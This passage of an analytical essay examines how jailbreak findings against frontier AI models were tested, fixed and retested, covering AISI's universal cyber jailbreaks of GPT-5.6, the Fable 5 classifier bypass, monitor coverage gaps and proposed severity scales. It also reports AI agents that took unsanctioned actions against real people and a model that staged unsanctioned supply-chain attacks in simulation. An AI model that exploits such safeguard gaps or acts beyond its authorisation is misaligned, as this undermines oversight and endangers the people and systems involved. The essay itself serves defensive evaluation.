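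In the system card, OpenAI also says the final launch configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks "from these campaigns". Those were separate campaigns by other outside red-teamers, so the statement doesn't cover AISI's jailbreak.

Those campaigns included a kind of retest. They helped confirm that later versions of the safeguards held up better against jailbreak strategies that had worked earlier. OpenAI doesn't say how many jailbreaks there were, or whether the outsiders or its own staff ran the final check.

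Expert testers also attacked GPT-5.5's biological safeguards. With sustained effort, they got harmful answers from the model itself, but a monitor identified the most serious jailbreaks, and OpenAI says the final system blocked them. This is a mitigation that works only while the monitor is running and correctly configured.

### GPT-5.6: new jailbreaks in every round

OpenAI and AISI worked in several rounds on the safeguards for GPT-5.6, which came out on 9 July 2026. AISI attacked the safeguards and reported its jailbreaks, OpenAI changed the system, and AISI attacked again. AISI had grey-box access (a partial view of the defence's inner workings), so it could read the monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of the policies and the classifiers' decisions as they happened.

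OpenAI reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round. Many took only hours to develop. The jailbreaks did not appear to lower the model's performance on public benchmarks, and some let it complete long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits.

OpenAI considers universal jailbreaks the main danger because a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. Finding a new jailbreak for each exchange would soon become slow and expensive, and a universal jailbreak spares the attacker from having to do so.

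AISI's separate tests of the model's abilities give some idea of what an attacker would gain. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. AISI concluded that Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak security once it was inside, but warned that the simulation was much simpler than a real network.

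Every round after the first also retested the previous round's fixes. Whether those fixes passed depends on how the finding is worded, as it did with the records service. If each finding was "this jailbreak works", OpenAI may have been right to close them all. It says it reproduces, mitigates and retests reported jailbreaks, and it doesn't mention any old one working again. But if the finding was "an attacker can get this model to carry out long cyberattacks", AISI reopened it in every round.

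At launch, OpenAI said it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks that AISI had reported. OpenAI didn't claim in that statement that the fixes succeeded, and it gives no outside test results for fixes it made after the last round. AISI expected that more red-teaming would turn up similar jailbreaks.

OpenAI's own measurements support that expectation. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, its monitoring system caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology cases but only 80.6% of the cyber ones, missing almost one in five cyber cases that an attacker could exploit.

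AISI's times of six hours on GPT-5.5 and "hours" on GPT-5.6 don't show that the safeguards failed to improve. By July, AISI had more practice, and it could see much of the defence. OpenAI doesn't say what AISI could see in April, so the two tests may have been quite different.

Still, AISI found these jailbreaks despite OpenAI's own automated search, which is good evidence that outsiders can find a lot that even a very large internal search misses.

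### The private firms that tested GPT-5.6

Four private red-team organisations also tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month from 3 June. Like AISI, they could see the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' decisions. OpenAI changed its policies and safeguards as their reports came in, and says it mitigated all their findings before launch. It doesn't say how many findings there were or whether the firms attacked the final version.

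OpenAI says it mitigated everything the firms found, but says only that it worked to mitigate what AISI found. The difference may be only a matter of wording, or AISI's jailbreaks may have arrived later or been harder to block.

OpenAI prefers to use firms that have tested several of its models, because they already know its policies and can build on attacks from earlier tests. This saves time but makes the firms somewhat less independent.

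### Claude Fable 5: a disputed finding

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was released for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

Three days later the US government imposed export controls on both models, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, wherever they lived. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

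Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of the finding and the fix. The Amazon researchers prompted Fable 5 in a way that led it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code to show how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic responded by training a new classifier to block this behaviour. The company says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that any answers that still get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic doesn't say how many more, or how many attempts the 99% figure is based on.

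### Was the Fable 5 finding minor?

Anthropic argues that it was, because less capable models could do the same things. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all identified the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model it tried, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit demonstration. Attackers who can get this help from other models gain little by getting it from Fable 5.

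Anthropic also says the researchers only unblocked requests within what it calls a safety margin. Its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, so that only those that look clearly safe get through. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. By its account, the technique unblocked some routine defensive work but nothing close to the dangerous requests the classifiers are meant to stop.

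This is a reasonable argument, but the comparison covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. The results with weaker models show that those vulnerabilities were easy to find, but not what the same technique would have produced on harder ones.

Anthropic says Amazon's technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos. A tester could check this using Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. The tester would collect tasks that Mythos 5 can do and Opus 4.8 can't, then try them on Fable 5 using Amazon's technique. Anthropic's argument would be much stronger if Fable 5 failed or refused nearly all of them, but if it completed many, the finding was serious. Anthropic doesn't report a test like this.

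Even a minor finding can show that a safeguard failed. If the strangers' files in the records service had contained only public information, the leak would have done little harm, but the ownership check would still have been missing. Similarly, Fable 5's classifiers let through something that Anthropic had set them to block.

### What CAISI is said to have found

Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested both the old safeguards and the new ones and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Testing a system before and after a repair is the right design for a retest. But this is the company's one-sentence summary of CAISI's work, and it leaves out how many attacks CAISI tried, how long it spent and what access it had.

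The summary also contains the same praise for the old and new safeguards, although Amazon's researchers had already found a way past the old ones. It therefore can't show that the new classifier is an improvement. It also doesn't specify whether CAISI tried Amazon's technique.

The government's decision to lift export controls doesn't fill this gap. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the controls ended after Anthropic added more safeguards. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter in which the Commerce Secretary tells Anthropic that it no longer needs a licence to export the models. The quoted sentence doesn't describe any test of the classifier.

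CAISI doesn't answer to Anthropic, but it is part of the department that imposed the controls and then lifted them. This is another reason to want CAISI to publish its own account of its results, with numbers.

Anthropic also wrote on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. The public had had access to the model for only three days before the shutdown, so this was weak evidence of how it would do against many outside attackers. Anthropic has since opened a HackerOne programme where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks.

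The company also promised to notify government partners when it learns of significant jailbreaks, and to share the safeguards it builds in response so that the partners can test them independently. This is close to a promise of independent retesting, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to waiting for the result before it treats a jailbreak as fixed, or commit anyone to publishing the result.

### GPT-6 Astra: old jailbreaks stopped working

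OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It was the first model the company rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest level. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A universal jailbreak for Astra would therefore be more dangerous than one for GPT-5.6.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company replayed jailbreaks from earlier testing. It measured the results on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that a model has to turn into working attacks. Neither the previously reported cyber jailbreaks nor systematic variations on established attacks produced a qualifying exploit.

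OpenAI then searched for new techniques and found more jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. It added mitigations and says it is still testing them against new and adapted attacks. Much the same happened in AISI's rounds on GPT-5.6, where new attacks succeeded after OpenAI had dealt with the reported ones. For Astra, OpenAI itself did the attacking, fixing and retesting. It doesn't say whether the old jailbreaks it replayed included AISI's.

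Four private organisations also tested Astra and found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria. A qualifying jailbreak had to make the model do something OpenAI's policies prohibit. OpenAI then checked how much of the model's ability remained. A jailbreak that worked but left Astra too impaired to develop exploits might not have counted.

This is a better result than OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6, but the tests may have differed. The GPT-5.6 testers could read the monitor's reasoning, while OpenAI mentions only that the Astra testers got feedback on blocking decisions at different stages of the defence. If the Astra testers could see less, they would have found it harder to work out why their attacks failed. OpenAI also doesn't say how many hours they spent.

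The card's section on safeguards reports no jailbreak test by AISI or CAISI. The lack of an AISI test is the most important omission, because AISI had broken the safeguards of GPT-5.5 and then those of GPT-5.6 in every round. If AISI had tried and failed to break Astra's safeguards, that would have been much stronger evidence that they work than the same result from a team with an unknown record.

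Before the release, OpenAI said it would work with government agencies and some safety organisations to test Astra's capabilities, which is different from testing whether its safeguards hold. AISI did test Astra and reported on 28 September that, in simulations, the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. This result concerns what Astra does on its own initiative and doesn't show how hard it is to jailbreak.

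### An outside measurement of both kinds of error

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, ran the most informative outside comparison in the Astra card. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, with their safeguards on, using requests it thought a model should refuse and harmless ones.

| SecureBio's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Requests it should refuse: refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
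| Harmless requests: allowed | 99% | 95.3% |

Out of 1,000 requests that should be refused, Sol would answer 338 and Astra would answer 171. Out of 1,000 harmless requests, Sol would refuse 10 and Astra would refuse 47. The safeguards improved, but partly because Astra refuses more requests of both kinds.

OpenAI's own biology test had much better results. Without the surrounding classifiers, Astra gave unsafe replies to only 0.2% of the most severe requests, compared with 5.7% for Sol. OpenAI and SecureBio used different requests, and SecureBio may apply a stricter standard. SecureBio has also noted that the answers a model gives when it doesn't refuse vary a lot in how risky they are. So the 17.1% of requests that Astra didn't refuse aren't all dangerous failures, but SecureBio's outside test found many more replies to examine than OpenAI's did.

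A company's choice of attacks can also make a new model look better than it is. OpenAI says that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, while Sol refused 59%. The attacks in those tests were designed to beat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly. OpenAI partly allowed for this by taking half the prompts from an automated attacker that it hadn't used in training Astra.

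On 22 September OpenAI added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, with the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts. AISI had repeatedly bypassed those safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol refuses 79.8% of OpenAI's list of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The new model may therefore refuse AISI's jailbreaks even if they could still get past the monitor, but someone would have to retry them to find out.

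### What privileged and ordinary access each reveal

| Model and tester | What the tester could see | What the tester found | Outside check of the final fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, AISI | Not stated | Universal jailbreak in six hours | AISI was unable to verify it |
| GPT-5.6, AISI | Monitor's reasoning, policy wording, classifier decisions | Universal jailbreaks in every round | None reported after the last round |
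| GPT-5.6, four firms | Monitor's reasoning, classifier decisions | Number not given | Not stated |
| Fable 5, Amazon | Not stated | A way to get some blocked security work | CAISI tested the new safeguards, according to Anthropic |
| Astra, four firms | Blocking decisions at different stages | Nothing that met OpenAI's criteria | Not applicable |

Privileged access helps testers find weaknesses quickly. When a request fails, an ordinary user may not know whether the model refused, a classifier blocked the request or the monitor blocked the reply. A tester who can see which layer was responsible knows what to change next. If she can also read the policy, she can look for harmful requests that its wording misses.

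For this reason, a skilled tester's failed attack is stronger evidence that a fix works if the tester had privileged access. A successful attack with that access is harder to interpret, because a real attacker wouldn't have had the same access. Privileged access doesn't always determine whether an attack succeeds, though, as Nasr and colleagues' attacks on MELON showed.

Outside testing of very capable models also has risks. During one of AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol ran code on an external service and set off a security alert in AISI's systems. AISI later disclosed a more serious incident, in which AI agents in a routine cyber test took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. OpenAI now recommends security controls to outside testers doing higher-risk work. These incidents are good reasons to limit who gets a model with its safeguards off, but they apply much less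 to replaying a jailbreak on a product already on sale.

Someone with an ordinary account tests what customers have and doesn't need the company's agreement to start. The connection OpenAI gave its GPT-5.6 testers was meant to mirror the product, but the trouble with GPT-5.5 shows that a version prepared for testers can be wrong.

She also faces defences that a special connection might leave out. OpenAI can restrict or ban accounts that repeatedly ask for prohibited help, under rules that vary between products. With Astra, it applies a stricter refusal policy to accounts it considers higher risk. A tester who sends hundreds of attacks from one account could therefore be measuring that stricter policy, while an attacker with a new account would face the normal one. She should record each account's history and repeat her successful attacks from a fresh account.

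Ordinary testers also need to try more than one way of reaching the model. OpenAI has a monitor that checks for Astra acting beyond its user's instructions, but doesn't apply it to one of the interfaces that software developers use. On some other requests, the monitor can raise an alert but can't automatically pause the conversation. A fix that relied on this monitor could pass a retest in ChatGPT but fail elsewhere.

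Failed attacks are hard to interpret when testers have only ordinary access. A tester who sees only refusals can't tell whether she was close to getting through, and the company may change the system while she is working. Fifty blocked attempts from a public account could mean that the fix works, that the account has been flagged, or that the attack needed a small change.

The two types of access work best in sequence. Testers with privileged access are the most likely to find new jailbreaks, so they should look for them before release. After release, someone outside the company should replay the successful ones from ordinary accounts and publish the results. For GPT-5.5, that would have meant testing AISI's existing jailbreak on the version customers were using.

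## When is sign-off enough, and can a jailbreak finding ever be closed?

A full retest can take a skilled person hours or days, and many organisations can't keep up with new findings even without retesting fixes. The engineer's sign-off is enough for some fixes, but it isn't obvious that any test could justify closing a jailbreak finding.

### The case against retesting every fix

AI tools have made flaws much easier to find than to deal with. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organisations its strongest models to look for weaknesses in important software. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that these organisations found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. More than 33,000 of the flaws found so far are rated critical or high. Retesting those 33,000 at half a day each would take one tester about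 75 years. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because the figures come from a survey of a limited number of partners.

Open-source projects have the same problem with far fewer staff. OpenSSL, which makes widely used encryption software, received about nine security reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now gets as many as 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*. A little over 400 vulnerability reports in the past year led to 43 CVEs. The rest took about as much expert attention, and sometimes more, because it is often harder to show that nobody can exploit something than to confirm that somebody can. Retesting a good fix is hard for the same reason.

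Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, makes a similar point about curl, the data-transfer program he leads. Assessing a report takes hours to days, while the fix is usually quick once someone has confirmed the flaw. A thorough retest could easily take more work than the repair.

Some projects are also losing a source of testers. Curl ended its bug bounty early in 2026 because it was getting so many poor AI-written reports. The reports have since improved, but their number hasn't fallen. TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* reports that Google stopped accepting submissions to its open-source reward programme on 1 October and will reassess it in early 2027. Without a bounty programme, a project has no ready way to pay the original reporter for a retest.

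Help Net Security's *Nearly half of big firms shelve or close vulnerability findings* (2026) reports a survey by the security company ProjectDiscovery. Nearly half of security teams at organisations with at least 5,000 employees close or deprioritise findings without fully verifying them, citing a lack of time. The survey asked whether teams confirm that a finding is real, not whether they confirm that a fix works, but a team with no time for the first check probably has none for the second. Half of all respondents said that hiring more people wouldn't solve the problem.

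Testing can also delay a patch. The same article cites Mandiant's estimate that attackers took an average of seven days to exploit a vulnerability in 2025, down from 63 in 2018. Holding back a patch for a week of testing could use up all of that time. Gorenc of the Zero Day Initiative said in Security Compass' *Google: Insufficient and rushed patching leads to more zero-day exploits* that testing for variants can grow until it delays an update beyond a reasonable release date, but also that vendors who don't look for variants end up treating symptoms.

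A quick retest can do harm, because a customer who sees "retested" beside the records finding may stop asking about it, even though the tester repeated only one request.

### What can be done about the cost

The objection about delay mostly doesn't apply if the company releases the fix first and keeps the finding open until the retest. A bad fix usually leaves customers no worse off, although a few fixes introduce new flaws.

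Public patches are a harder case because they show attackers where the flaw was. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) covers Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit, so projects need to release patches faster. But an incomplete public fix gives attackers a clue while leaving customers exposed. For open-source software, it seems worth spending a few hours looking for the same mistake elsewhere before release and running the slower tests afterward.

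Automation handles most replays. A tool such as AWS's can rerun an old attack after every change and takes little staff time. AI agents could do more of the remaining work, but companies restrict the models that are best at it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives results for Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of multistage cyberattacks. For ordinary users, the safeguards blocked all 50 trials at the first prompt. The model completed four trials with the access Anthropic gives vetted defenders and 34 with the access it gives vetted red teams.

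Individual researchers can't currently get red-team access. The defenders' tier covers checking whether a vulnerability is real, so it may be enough for a replay. But a researcher who wants to retest her own finding with an adaptive attack may have to use a weaker tool than the company's red team has.

For low-severity findings, sampling is a reasonable compromise. A company that closes 1,000 of them a year on sign-off could retest a random 60, chosen after the engineers have signed off. That would take 30 working days, compared with 500 to retest them all. If all 60 fixes hold, the failure rate is probably below 5%. That could still mean almost 50 bad fixes, so sampling suits findings where a few failures would do little damage. If several of the 60 fail, the company should retest more fixes of the same kind.

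The tracker can reduce false assurance by recording what the tester did. "Original request blocked on 3 March" is less likely to mislead a customer than "verified".

Few people can break a well-defended AI model, and none of this adds to their number. The best a company can do is save them for its most serious findings.

### Four findings and how to close them

The records service could apply these rules to four findings of different kinds:

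| Finding | Who verifies the fix | Test | Status after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server lacks a software update | The engineer, using an automated scan | Check which version is running on every server | Closed, subject to random sampling |
| Users can read strangers' records | The tester who found it | All nine steps of an ordinary retest, soon after release | Verified, then closed |
| A jailbreak produces one kind of fraudulent letter | An internal team that didn't make the fix | Repeated replays, small changes to the attack, other prohibited requests and harmless requests | This technique closed for the tested version, and the wider problem left open |
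| A universal jailbreak | Outside testers who have broken the old version | An adaptive attack with a budget set in advance, then replays from ordinary accounts | Mitigated, with the test's budget and an expiry date |

Sign-off is enough for the missing update because anyone can check whether it has been installed. The engineer didn't design the repair, so his theory of the flaw hardly matters. The update may be faulty, as NVIDIA's first Container Toolkit patch was, and a version scan would miss that. But it makes more sense for the vendor to have its patch retested than for each customer to do so.

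If the records in the second row were already public, the company could put the access-control flaw in the pool of low-severity findings that it samples. How much testing a fix gets should depend more on the harm it would cause by failing than on the type of flaw.

The boundary between the last two rows is less clear. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the harmful requests in one area of risk. Before the repair, the jailbreak of the records assistant worked on 29 of 40 prohibited requests (72.5%), so it would narrowly miss that threshold and get the easier test. A company needs a better way to decide which jailbreaks are serious.

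### Anthropic's severity scale

After the government shut down access to Fable 5 over a disputed jailbreak, Anthropic proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria. It published a fuller draft in July 2026. The first two criteria concern what the attacker gets, and the other two concern how soon the jailbreak could cause trouble:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
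- Breadth is how many different attack tasks the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The scores add up to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. The scorer can raise the final level, for example if nobody can block the technique soon, but can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, even if it is public and works on every request.

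Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of Java software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had made a model find Log4Shell before anyone else could. Today the same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw.

This is sensible for deciding what to fix first, but it means a jailbreak can drop to the lowest level without anyone fixing it. The score can also rise without any change to the model. A technique that a trusted reporter keeps secret scores zero for discoverability, then scores the maximum once someone posts it online. So a company should rescore its open jailbreaks regularly and shouldn't close one just because its score has fallen.

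If a jailbreak's severity is judged against existing tools, and those tools include other companies' models, one powerful model with poor safeguards lowers the severity of jailbreaks in all the others. Each company could then correctly say that its own jailbreak adds little to what attackers can already do.

### Has anyone adopted it?

Nobody seems to have adopted the draft as it stands, but in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, published a similar scheme, version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* calls the two documents strikingly similar, but has no confirmation that Anthropic helped write the second.

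The Forum scores each criterion from zero to three:

| Criterion | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models and tools | Close to what the model could do without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | A skilled person has to steer it | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
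| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

The Forum's top score for capability gain is easier to check than Anthropic's. Anthropic reserves its highest score for output that is at an expert's level or greatly speeds up experts' work, and deciding whether output qualifies takes judgement. Under the Forum's definition, a tester could compare the jailbroken model with a version that has no safeguards on the same tasks, much as OpenAI did when it measured how far a jailbreak impaired GPT-5.6.

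The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the Forum plans to test it against different jailbreaks. Meanwhile, some organisations use their own scales. 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI models, uses its own system to score the hundreds of reports it receives each month.

A severity score can tell a company which test a fix deserves, but Anthropic's draft doesn't set a test that the fix must pass.

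### When developers score their own jailbreaks

A developer that scores jailbreaks of its own safeguards is signing off on its own work. The company that built the safeguard decides how badly the safeguard failed, and a low score spares the company work and embarrassment. After Fable 5, it also has reason to fear that a high score could lose it weeks of sales.

The rule against lowering the final level helps only if someone first scores the jailbreak fairly. A developer that gives it zero for capability gain doesn't have to consider the other three criteria. Anthropic made a similar argument about Amazon's finding when it said weaker models could do the same things. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agrees that the jailbreak was minor at most, but acknowledges knowing very little about the specifics, which will often be true of outsiders.

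Only the developer has certain information, including what its model can do with the safeguards off, so excluding the developer would make the scores worse. It would be better for the developer and the person who reported the jailbreak to each score it before seeing the other's result. If they disagree by more than one level, a third party could decide. Publishing all four scores would let outsiders see whether a low rating depends entirely on the capability gain.

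### Closing one technique at a time

Suppose the company behind the records assistant changes its classifier every Monday. It could close each jailbreak once a retest shows the technique no longer works, and keep a permanent entry for jailbreaks in general.

OpenAI handles reported jailbreaks in roughly this way, and it also promises continuous automated red teaming while GPT-5.6 is in service. The policy lets a developer make a modest claim that it can support, namely that a particular technique failed on a particular version.

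The company can keep up with weekly classifier changes by replaying its saved jailbreaks every Monday. If it has 200 jailbreaks and tries each one 300 times, that takes 60,000 automated requests. When an old jailbreak works again, the company reopens the finding the same day. Without these replays, every closed finding would apply only to a classifier that the company had already replaced.

The list of closed jailbreaks can keep growing while attackers still get in, as AISI did in every round on GPT-5.6. The permanent entry is meant to show this, but people tend to ignore an entry that never changes. So it needs an owner, a review date and the result of the latest attempt to find a new jailbreak.

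### Closing against a stated bar

The company could instead decide how much resistance is enough, and close the finding for a limited time if the safeguards meet that bar. The bar could be a number of expert hours, an attack success rate or an amount of money.

*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) describes 1,500 attacks on each of four models, built from more than 60 publicly documented techniques. Of these attacks, 1,000 were random combinations of techniques, and experts guided the other 500. FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a search costing more than $14,200 found none.

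The bar clearly separates the two pairs of models. It also uses the same attacks for every company, whereas developers have usually compared a new model's safeguards with their own previous model's, as *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out.

But GPT-5.6 Sol met this bar in the same month that OpenAI reported AISI's universal jailbreaks. Both results can be right, because FAR.AI used known techniques, while AISI's experts adapted theirs with grey-box access. FAR.AI calls its standard a floor and says that meeting it doesn't make a model secure. A developer that met the bar could claim that a search of this kind and cost had failed, but not that a universal jailbreak costs $14,200.

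A pass threshold based on attack success rates needs to specify the number of attempts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against chemical misuse. In November 2026 the rate was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, so only Astra would meet a 2% threshold. But if attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would get past Astra's safeguards about 19% of the time. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the tracker also found that these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

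Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass them. An independent verifier could do the same with the retest that decides whether a finding is closed. The company should know how hard the retest will be but not which attacks it includes.

Weekly classifier changes are a serious problem for this policy. If every change invalidated the last result, testers would have to repeat a 40-hour adaptive test every week. That is 2,080 hours a year, or more than one full-time expert for a single model. If changes never invalidated the result, the company could still be advertising a test of a classifier it replaced months ago.

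A workable version might combine weekly replays with a few hours of adaptive testing, and repeat the full 40 hours every quarter. The company would also repeat the full test early if the classifier had changed too much. It should measure that change against the last fully tested version, because twelve small weekly changes can add up to a very different classifier.

The expiry date is useful even if the model never changes, because attackers and their tools improve.

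### Never closing, only monitoring

The third policy is to leave every jailbreak finding open, watch for misuse and respond to it. It has some support from Anthropic, which says it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. In an earlier report on its safeguards, Anthropic warned that their effectiveness "may shift dynamically" and promised continued monitoring.

A developer that keeps every finding open forever can say that it is watching, and perhaps how quickly it responds, but it can't say that any fix works. Managers also can't use the list to see whether the safeguards are getting better, and engineers have no deadline to meet.

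Weekly changes don't make monitoring results expire, but they do make the figures hard to interpret. Suppose the monitor flags 400 conversations one week and 250 the next, after an update to the classifier. Attackers may have given up, or the new classifier may be missing more attacks. To find out which, the company would have to run known attacks through the monitor after every update and count how many it catches, which is a form of retesting.

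Rare attacks are also hard to see in ordinary traffic. OpenAI forecasts how often a new model will break its rules by having the model answer a sample of past conversations. It expected GPT-5.6 Sol to produce about 8.6 harassment policy violations per 100,000 conversation turns. This method works well for common failures, but one attacker with a universal jailbreak might account for 50 turns in 100 million, and almost no sample would include them.

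The policies work better together. The company could close findings about individual techniques, which gives engineers something to finish, and keep one permanently open entry for universal jailbreaks. That entry would show the latest full test, with its budget, result and expiry date. Monitoring would run continuously and could trigger a new test before that date. A customer could then see that last month's jailbreak no longer works and that testers needed, say, nine hours to find another.

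### Jailbreaks that may not be worth fixing

Blocking a jailbreak can do more harm than good. Willison (2026) quotes an argument that the prompts in the Fable 5 case worked because they were ordinary defensive requests. On this view, nobody could remove the behaviour without making the model worse at fixing bugs and checking patches. Anthropic's fix flags more harmless requests than before, which would also hinder engineers who use the model to retest their own software.

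If a developer decides not to fix such a jailbreak, it should record the finding as an accepted risk and review that decision for each new model. Prompts that get today's model to find only easy flaws might get the next one to find flaws that no other tool can.
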